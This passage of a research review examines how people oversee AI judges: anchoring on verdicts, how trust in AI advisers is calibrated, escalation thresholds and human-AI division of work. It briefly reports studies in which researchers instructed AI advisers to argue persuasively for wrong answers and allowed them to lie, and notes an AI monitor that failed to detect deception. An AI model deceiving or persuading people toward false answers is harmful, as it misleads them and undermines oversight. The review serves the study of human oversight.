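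Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions, and Llama against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's. If suggestions mainly help people notice themes, both models' scores should rise in this test too, but if people mostly adopt what they see, each model's score should rise mainly against labels from people who saw its own suggestions. Until someone separates the explanations, the score of 0.79 can't serve as a measure of GPT-4's accuracy.

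### Planted errors on an objective task

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known correct answers. It showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and participants decided whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Each person saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Of those seven figures, three were right and four were wrong.

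People judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. People reviewing an AI judge may likewise catch obvious mistakes but miss those that take knowledge to find.

The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless changes. They were slightly more accurate than the other half (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds.

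Beck and colleagues found that participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographics did. About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey of these attitudes at least a week earlier. Those with more negative views of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Developers shouldn't necessarily recruit sceptics to review every judge. More than half of the figures that counted were wrong, so rejecting more of them was likely to improve accuracy. Suppose a sceptic's rejection rate is ten percentage points higher for both wrong and correct figures. This raises accuracy by about 1.4 points when four in seven figures are wrong, but lowers it by 7.6 points when the judge is right 88% of the time. Sceptics would remain useful with an accurate judge only if they were better at telling its correct verdicts from its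 wrong ones, which the reported results don't establish.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no significant effect, in line with the bonus test by Jain and colleagues. The bonus was only £0.75, and most participants could expect not to win it. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI figures, so it can show how people's handling of suggestions varied, but not how much the suggestions changed their answers. The studies by Schroeder and colleagues and Jain and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect because they included comparisons with unaided people.

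### Scoring a judge against people who have seen its verdicts

Developers often check a judge by asking people to review its verdicts and counting how many they leave unchanged. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that this makes the evaluation circular. Reviewers who see the judge's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it, especially under time pressure, so their labels contain some of the judge's mistakes. If developers use those labels to calibrate or train the judge, the mistakes count as correct answers and the errors compound.

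The size of the distortion depends on two kinds of mistake by the reviewers. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, reviewers wrongly change a share o of its correct verdicts, and they accept a share u of its wrong ones. If a verdict can take only two values, the judge's apparent accuracy is:

apparent accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × u

The judge looks better than it is whenever the wrong verdicts that reviewers accept outnumber the correct ones that they change.

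The results from Jain and colleagues include gold labels as well as ratings made with and without the judge's help, so they allow a rough estimate of how much showing raters the verdict inflates the judge's measured accuracy. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the judge's real accuracy was 60.5%. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict accepted 86% of its correct verdicts and about 55% of its wrong ones. If their ratings were used as the answer key, the judge would appear to be right about 74% of the time, more than 13 points above its real accuracy. If the key came from raters who saw only search results and evidence, the figure would be about 62%.

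The judge would score about 58% against unaided raters, slightly below its real accuracy, because each time they are wrong about a sentence the judge got right, the mistake counts against the judge. Low agreement with unaided raters can therefore understate a judge's accuracy, and this may have happened to GPT-4 in the New York task.

Adding more raters can reduce the errors of unaided people but may strengthen the effect of anchoring. Unaided raters agreed with the judge on 38.5% of the sentences it got wrong. If five of them voted independently, the majority would agree with it on only 29%. Raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict agreed with it on 55% of those sentences, and a majority of five would agree on 59%. Real raters don't err independently, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why adding raters can't correct the labels when each rater leans towards the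 same wrong verdict.

High agreement among the reviewers does not show that their labels are good either. When several people see the same suggestion, they will agree more with one another because each moves towards it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that researchers who treat such agreement as evidence of good labels are assuming that the model understands the categories better than people do.

The simplest protection against anchoring is to record people's answers before they see the judge's. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* made their own judgements before seeing the model's output, which preserved their independent labels and still let an expert reconsider the disagreements. Dietz accepts that unaided labelling removes anchoring but objects that it leaves experts without support on tiring work, where their standards may drift. She proposes that experts list the facts a good answer should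 contain and that the judge only check which answers contain them. She describes a prototype but doesn't test whether it produces more accurate scores.

Labelling without a model's help also takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of how to label emotions in text with language models, two annotators first corrected a model's visible labels on 40 passages and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for the next 160 passages. The small drop suggests that anchoring was weak in this case, although a test with two people could easily miss a moderate effect. A blind check on a sample of the later passages would have shown whether the annotators still judged independently after many more hours of reviewing the model's labels.

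## Whether experience with a judge corrects trust

People who use an AI judge every day have many chances to learn how accurate it is. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, describes this learning as a loop in which users trust an output, act on it and adjust their trust, becoming more aware of the model's limits each time. But users' accounts can't show whether their trust ended up matching the model's accuracy. Experiments that control the AI's accuracy can show this, and in them people's trust matches the accuracy much better when they find out how often the AI was right.

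### Advertised accuracy and accuracy in use

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how a model's advertised accuracy and its accuracy in use affected people's trust in it. The model predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. It was not a language model, so the study is indirect evidence about AI judges.

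In the first of three preregistered experiments, 1,994 online workers each predicted 40 outcomes. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some groups that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told another group nothing. After 20 predictions, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every group.

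Before this screen appeared, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had heard a figure of 90% or 95%. The advertised figure explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. The share of variation it explained in people's trust ratings also fell, from 4.9% to 0.8%.

A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions (55%, 80% or 100%) but kept its later predictions the same for everyone. People who had seen higher accuracy followed the later predictions more and reported more trust, whether the advertised accuracy was 50% or 90%. The advertised figure also had some effect.

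People also seem to have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, they followed it more after seeing that it had scored 80%, even if the researchers had led them to expect 95%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched 80% on their own. An AI judge that falls short of its advertised accuracy could likewise gain a user's trust if the user has just done worse than the judge.

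Yin and colleagues warn that a score on a few items can mislead users. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or lower on about one in five sets of 20 items, and users who see such a score would trust the model too little.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four preregistered experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions with known answers on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

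The first four conversations gave the adviser, a language model, a track record. The researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. In every group, it supported the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

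The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Experiments 1 and 2 used the question each person had been least sure about, and Experiments 3 and 4 used one they had answered confidently.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers revealed? | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 people | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
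| 2: AI, 128 people | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation, 106 people | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation, 97 people | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: written hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: written hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI, 140 people | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person, 123 people | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not. With feedback, people followed an adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). A rough calculation suggests that the reliable adviser's true advantage without feedback could be up to about 10 points, far less than the 46 points observed with feedback.

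In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, against the correct answer the person had been most confident about. A perfect record up to then led two-thirds of people to give up their correct answer. They had reason to doubt themselves, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But the result shows that learning an adviser's average accuracy doesn't protect people from its occasional errors, and may make them more vulnerable.

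### High initial reliance

In Experiment 4, people adopted the AI adviser's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the adviser until it proved itself. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. In Experiment 2, where people got no feedback, their reliance did not clearly change from one conversation to the next. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when feedback reveals mistakes.

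The claim that people gain little trust is less secure. In Experiment 4, the adviser defended a correct answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, so persuading people was harder in the last ones. When the researchers corrected for this in an exploratory analysis, a perfect record raised reliance from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), while a record of two right and two wrong lowered it from 74% to 55%. With feedback, people may gain trust about as readily as they lose it.

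### Hints and human advisers

The written hints in Experiment 3 named an answer and gave no reasons, much like a bare verdict. Across all groups, people followed hints 17% of the time and conversational advisers 42% of the time. With feedback, a perfect record multiplied the odds of following a conversational adviser by about 8 and a hint by about 5, but the difference between these effects was not significant. People can apparently learn from results alone, without any rapport, whether a source is worth following.

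In Experiment 4, some participants acted as advisers and the rest made the decisions, always with feedback. Across all five conversations, decision-makers' final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the decision-maker's first answer. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%.

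This gap doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, though 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', and its arguments were probably better. When defending a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found almost no preference for machine advice when the advice was identical.

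### What people said about the advisers

After the last conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. In Experiment 1, where they got feedback, the average was 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right and 2.5 for the one that had always been wrong. Their estimates of how often the adviser had said incorrect things also ranked the advisers correctly, at 3.0 for the best, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the worst. Yet 61% had just followed the worst adviser on a question they were unsure about. People may follow an adviser they have little trust in if they have no better idea of their own.

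Without feedback, people's stated trust only weakly reflected the adviser's record. In Experiment 2, people thought the consistently right adviser had made fewer mistakes (3.0, against 4.0 for each of the other two), but said they would be about equally likely to follow all three. In Experiment 3, even people's estimates of how often the adviser was wrong matched its record only if they had received feedback.

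People without feedback did notice some of the mistakes. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was correct and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Hints produced no such difference during the first four questions, probably because they contained no argument that people could find a flaw in. But people who had resisted wrong answers in the conversations were no more sceptical of the AI in the last one. An editor might similarly overrule several of an AI judge's verdicts and still expect the next one to be right.

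### Agreement with one's own opinion

When nobody reveals the correct answer, people can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. If the person is better than chance and the two make independent errors, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often. The agreement formula for two-option questions can be rearranged to show how much more, where h is the person's accuracy and a the adviser's:

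agreement = (1 − h) + (2h − 1) × a

When a person is right 70% of the time, a 10-point rise in an adviser's accuracy increases how often the two agree by only 4 points. The same rise makes no difference if the person is right half the time, and it makes the two agree less often if the person is right less than half the time.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can use such a weak signal. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and were right about 71% of the time. Four simulated advisers gave them advice, two with 80% accuracy and two with 60%. At those rates, a person would agree with the better advisers on about 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. Half of the participants got no feedback, but after about 100 rounds with each adviser, they were still more influenced by the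 better ones (p = 0.01). They also gave the better advisers higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people weight agreement by their own confidence. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer can assume that an adviser who agrees has an 80% chance of being right, and that one who disagrees has a 20% chance. Averaging these chances over many questions gives an estimate of the adviser's accuracy. Unlike a simple count of agreements, this method can show people that an adviser is more accurate than they are, because the best advisers agree with them mostly when they are sure.

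In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants could not use agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy. Every adviser, accurate or not, agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, and participants were wrong on half of those questions. Without feedback, people who are usually right might learn more from an AI judge's agreement with them than these participants could.

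But agreement can also make people trust an adviser more when it is no more accurate. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) gave each of 301 people one of three models that predicted speed-dating outcomes. All three models were right on 70% of the first 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen because most people felt sure of the answer. The models matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. On ten later cases, where all three models made identical predictions, people relied more on their model if it had agreed with them more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate.

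In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Participants' reliance on the model then depended on this score, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect. Among participants who saw a score of 80%, those whose model had agreed with them more often rated it as more competent and reliable, but did not follow it more.

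The same tendency affects whom people choose to ask. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between two simulated advisers in nine experiments. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people overwhelmingly chose the accurate one if they had received feedback. Without feedback, their preferences varied widely.

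### How a shared mistake misleads a user

Suppose an editor checks 150 claims and compares her answers with those of two AI judges. She gets 90 of 100 ordinary claims right. The other 50 concern percentage changes, and she gets them all wrong because she thinks a rise from 4% to 6% is a 2% increase, when it is 50%. Each judge also gets 90 of the ordinary claims right, with errors independent of hers, so each agrees with her on 82 of them. Judge A gets every percentage claim right, while Judge B makes the same mistake as the editor.

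| | Accuracy | Agreement with the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 140/150 = 93% | 82/150 = 55% |
| Judge B | 90/150 = 60% | 132/150 = 88% |

If she treats agreement with her own answers as a sign of accuracy, she will distrust the excellent judge, Judge A, and trust the poor one, Judge B. Weighting by confidence doesn't help if she is 90% sure of every answer, since she would then estimate that Judge A is right 54% of the time and Judge B 80%. If she were only 60% sure of her answers about percentages, the estimates would be 64% and 70%, which are closer but still in the wrong order, and more experience would only make her surer of that order.

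### From persuasive advisers to AI judges

Jones and colleagues told the AI advisers in their experiments to persuade people and allowed them to lie, whereas an AI judge usually issues a verdict and perhaps a rationale. Hints were closer to verdicts, and people who were confident of their own answers rarely followed them. Participants were not paid for accuracy, and those who received no feedback were all students at one American university.

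Other differences make learning harder with a real judge. An adviser that is wrong four times out of four is easy to identify once the answers are known. But a judge that is right 85% of the time will make no mistakes in four verdicts about half the time. It also has an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in 20 verdicts, and one mistake in 20 is the average for a judge that is right 95% of the time. Users of AI judges also seldom learn the correct answer. Practice at the task does not make up for this, since the judge's full output still misled the practised raters in the DeepMind study.

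### Delayed and sampled feedback

Feedback sometimes arrives late, such as when a reader reports a false claim months later. It can still show whether the judge's verdict was right, but the user needs a record of that verdict and of how much they trusted it. The developer may also have replaced the model by then.

Late feedback is often selective too. In the earlier example, a fact-checking judge flags 45 false sentences and 95 true ones, and misses five false ones. If the editor cuts everything it flags, readers can complain only about the five it missed. The editor may learn that sentences the judge passes are nearly always true, without ever learning that two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

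Checking a random sample of verdicts, both flagged and unflagged, avoids this problem. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 verdicts will usually be within about four points of that figure. But an overall score doesn't show where the errors are. Judge B's score of 60% would give the editor good reason to distrust it on percentages, but it might also put her off using the judge for ordinary claims, where it is right 90% of the time. She would need separate results for each kind of claim to see the difference.

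Unlike a single score at the end, feedback on individual verdicts can also teach people which warning signs to pay attention to, as it probably did in the coloured-dots experiment by Li and Steyvers.

The correct answers must also come from a source other than the user's own opinion. If the editor marked the sample herself without looking anything up, she would count all of Judge A's verdicts on percentages as errors.

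## Checking a judge and dividing work with it

Everyday experience is a poor guide to an AI judge's accuracy, so users can test the judge on labelled items before relying on it. They can also organise the work so that the result depends less on their trust. For example, they can answer before seeing the judge's verdict, or let the judge decide only the items on which its confidence is high.

### Testing a judge on a labelled sample

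A developer can estimate a judge's accuracy by drawing a random sample of the items it will assess, having people label them without seeing its verdicts, and counting the matches. If 43 of 50 verdicts match (86%), the exact binomial 95% interval runs from 73% to 94%. A judge with 73% accuracy would match 43 or more labels in about one sample in 40, and a judge with 94% accuracy would match 43 or fewer about as rarely. The developer therefore can't tell whether the judge is wrong on about 6% of items or about 27%. If 430 of 500 verdicts matched, the interval would narrow to about 83% to 89%.

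Fifty labels are also too few to choose between similar judges. Suppose a second judge matches 40 of the same labels. Even if it made all seven of the first judge's mistakes and three more, the difference could easily be chance. When two equally accurate judges differ on three items, the same judge is right on all three a quarter of the time. Estimates for one kind of item are even less precise. If the sample includes ten medical claims and the judge gets nine right, its accuracy on medical claims could be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

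The interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled, not for a sample that differs from the cases the judge will handle later, or for labels that people gave after seeing the verdicts. It also becomes too optimistic if the developer keeps rewording the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the same 50 labels, so the final version needs a fresh sample.

### Standards that change during grading

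People may not know exactly what they are looking for until they have graded some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. GPT-4 proposes criteria, such as a word limit, which the user can edit. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one, some as code and some as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best fit those marks.

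Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen on a task that involved picking out well-known names from tweets. As they graded, they reworded their criteria, added new ones and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

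Criteria drift complicates the test on 50 labels. If an editor changes her idea of what makes a sentence "misleading" halfway through labeling, her 43 matches with the judge mix two standards. She would do better to settle her criteria on one batch and measure the judge on another.

When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the practitioners gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4. They had first looked over the results for all 100 tweets, but eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs that a check had marked as failing. This can reveal false alarms but not the bad outputs that every check passed.

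In a separate test, two of the researchers graded every output themselves and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades. For information extracted from medical calls, the resulting checks caught only a third of the 27 bad outputs. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs but also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones.

### What practitioners said about trusting a judge

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM, which built the tool they used. Each wrote criteria for six tasks. The judge assessed answers one at a time in three tasks and compared them in pairs in the other three. Participants could rerun the judge until they were satisfied with their criteria. They ran 131 evaluations, about 1.5 per participant on each task, so they were often satisfied quickly.

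After each task, participants rated their trust in the judge, using questions adapted from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and from Buçinca and colleagues. Trust did not differ significantly between the tasks or between the two forms of judging, but 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They found explanations more helpful when the judge assessed answers one at a time (p = 0.014).

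Participants who trusted the judge said that it agreed with them, that the same model had worked well for them before, or that its explanations were coherent. One participant who distrusted it complained that it had its own opinions and didn't apply their criteria.

The study recorded how often participants agreed with the judge, but not whether either was right. Agreement could also rise without the judge improving, because participants sometimes changed their answers between runs. One participant said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had, so some of these changes may have been corrections.

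Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and both let users decide when a judge was good enough. Some newer work uses a statistical rule instead. Li and colleagues, for example, label about 100 items from each new kind of task and use them to set how confident the judge must be before anyone accepts its verdict.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can follow advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 participants and a simulated AI that gave nutrition advice. In one version, people had to make their own decision first. In another, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask to see it. The experiment is indirect evidence about AI judges.

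Cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that were most effective at this, so a company that chose by user ratings would reject them. The designs also helped people more, on average, if they enjoyed mental effort.

People who have already answered may cling to a wrong answer. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.4, so people resisted wrong advice largely because they seldom changed their minds. Not everyone in these datasets had to answer first, so the rates don't show how much answering first contributed.

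Answering before seeing the judge's verdict also removes most of the time saving, because the person still does the whole task. An editor with 200 claims to check by evening may then have little reason to use a judge. She could still answer first on a random sample of claims and use those answers as independent labels for testing the judge.

### Passing on uncertain verdicts

Under an escalation rule, users accept a judge's verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise send the item to a person or a stronger judge. Li and colleagues applied this rule with JEV as the cheap first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. They fixed the threshold in advance and sent 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

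The saving depends on how good the first judge is at the task. On two new sets of questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but 74% of the pairs had to go to GPT-6 Astra, so the saving was about a quarter.

Developers who choose the threshold that looks best on about 100 labelled items have roughly a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues cut this risk to about 5% by accepting a threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval is good enough.

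If only the cases a judge is unsure about go to a second judge, the first judge's confident mistakes are never checked. JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to its mistakes when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one (AUC 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched). Escalating to another model would also help little on general prose with no evidence to check against, because no language model that Li and colleagues tested did much better than chance on it.

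### Guarantees of human agreement

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with human raters, α, and the acceptable risk that the procedure fails to deliver it, δ. The steps are:

1. People label a calibration set, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
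2. Starting from a very high threshold, the procedure counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items that reach it.
3. From this count, it calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate.
4. If the limit is no higher than α, it tries a lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

With λ as the chosen threshold, the guarantee is:

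P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Suppose 50 calibration items reach a threshold, the judge's verdicts match the human labels on 43 of them, and δ is 0.1. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is then 22.4%. Although the observed agreement is 86%, these labels can support a guarantee of only about 78%, not 80%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and δ set to 0.1. Their full system tried a small model first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, and gave no verdict if none was confident enough. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each with a different random split into 500 calibration items and a test set.

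| Method | Share of items given a verdict | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 Turbo at 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Accept GPT-4 Turbo at the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full system with guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The full system met its guarantee, but left 44% of the items for someone else to judge. That share depends on how well the judge's confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. To improve this separation, Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few examples of one person's preferences before asking for a verdict, repeated this with examples from other people, and averaged the probabilities. On chatbot answers, this method cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

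### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. A fact-checking judge calibrated on sports news may fall below the guaranteed level of agreement on election news. The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human raters, not correctness. It is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so agreement could be far lower on some topics, such as drug interactions.

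Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question the assumption that a judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement did not always increase with confidence. They trained a separate model to rank verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them, and report that the procedure then met its targets more often.

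Jin and colleagues say that the guarantee relies on this assumption, but the stopping rule doesn't strictly need it if the user fixes the list of thresholds in advance. To end on a bad threshold, the procedure must first wrongly pass the earliest bad one on the list, which has a probability of at most δ. If confidence is a poor guide, the more likely problem is that the procedure stops early and leaves people with more work.

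### Combining separate answers

Jain and colleagues describe combining a person's and an AI's ratings of the same item, as well as sending each item to only one of them. Berger and colleagues tested a simple way of combining answers, called the hybrid confirmation tree, which doesn't require anyone to work out how far to trust the AI. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

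In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than people given the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

The tree did better because, when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while advised people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time. The tree was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. The second person rejected 47% of them, while advised people rejected 80%, but these cases were less common.

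The researchers calculated the tree's results from answers that people had already given, so these tests did not try it as a working arrangement. Only the news headline dataset used a language model as a judge. The tree also takes more labour than advice does, because it needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Beating advice is also a lower bar than beating the judge. If everyone makes errors independently, each person is right with probability h, and the judge is right with probability a, then:

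tree accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

If people are right 70% of the time and the judge 85%, the tree is right 84.7% of the time. People who took advice at the average rates in the ten datasets would be right only 76.6% of the time. But a user who accepted every verdict would be right 85% of the time without any human work.

For questions with two possible answers, the tree is a majority vote between the judge and two people. It beats the judge alone only if:

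(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

If the judge is right 95% of the time, each person must be right more than 81% of the time for the tree to help. As judges improve, fewer groups of people will meet this condition.

### Letting the judge decide when it is confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared several ways of dividing fact-checking between people and an AI judge. The judge, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that a statement based on Wikipedia was true. The researchers corrected these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

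They first showed the estimates to 1,501 people, who each assessed 30 statements. Participants could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and saw the correct answer after each statement. When the judge's probability estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by always following it. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers used these results to design arrangements and tested them on about 2,000 new participants. In the two mixed arrangements, the judge decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest.

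| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the judge's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimates | 72.3% |
| The judge decides everything | 73.3% |
| Mixed, people don't see the estimates | 74.7% |
| Mixed, people see the estimates | 74.9% |

The better mixed arrangement beat the judge alone by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). It also more than halved the time people spent per statement, counting automated statements as taking no time. But showing people the estimates for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This makes sense, because an estimate near 50% gives people little information.

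Agarwal and colleagues also examined why people didn't follow the confident estimates more closely. People gave the judge's estimates roughly the right weight but put too much weight on their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the judge's estimates too little weight would add only 0.1.

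If this is right, a person can believe a judge about as much as they should and still rely on it too little. The calculation assumes that everyone combines information in the same way, and the researchers did not preregister it. They also told participants that the estimates were accurate on average, so the result may not apply to users who have to work out a judge's accuracy for themselves.

### A test across eight kinds of task

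*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining people and AI would also help on other tasks. Its senior researcher, Jain, had led the DeepMind study. The team collected 1,886 items from nine datasets, answers from more than 420 online participants, and 20 answers per item from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On most items the model had to answer a question, so the results are indirect evidence about AI judges. The three datasets about deception were closer to judging.

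The researchers dropped one dataset because the model was right on 98% of it, and used part of the rest to set their thresholds. On the remaining 952 items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Sending selected items to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four items. The study had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so always choosing whichever of the two was right could have reached about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was not reliable enough to identify these items. On the deception datasets, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

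Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the items on which the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is lower by less than one of the 122 test items. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

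In another version, the model split each item into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This did not help at all with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, its questions were about the gardening advice and never about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

### Why the gains differ

The clearest difference between these results and DeepMind's is how well people did when the AI was unsure:

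| Study | AI's accuracy when unsure | People's accuracy on similar items | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 60.5% | 71.3% | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 50% | 62% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 37.7% | 28.4% | 0.4 points |

The studies define "unsure" differently, and the figures for Agarwal and colleagues cover only statements that the judge rated 50% likely to be true. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because passing on doubtful items helps if people judge those items better than the AI does. People could look up many of the facts in the two fact-checking studies, while some of the questions used by Xu and colleagues required expert knowledge that most participants lacked.

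The findings are less consistent on whether the AI should also help people with those items. The judge's evidence seemed to help DeepMind's raters at first, but not once they had more practice. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no gain from showing people the judge's estimates. People can learn something new from quoted evidence even when the judge is undecided, but not from a probability near 50%.

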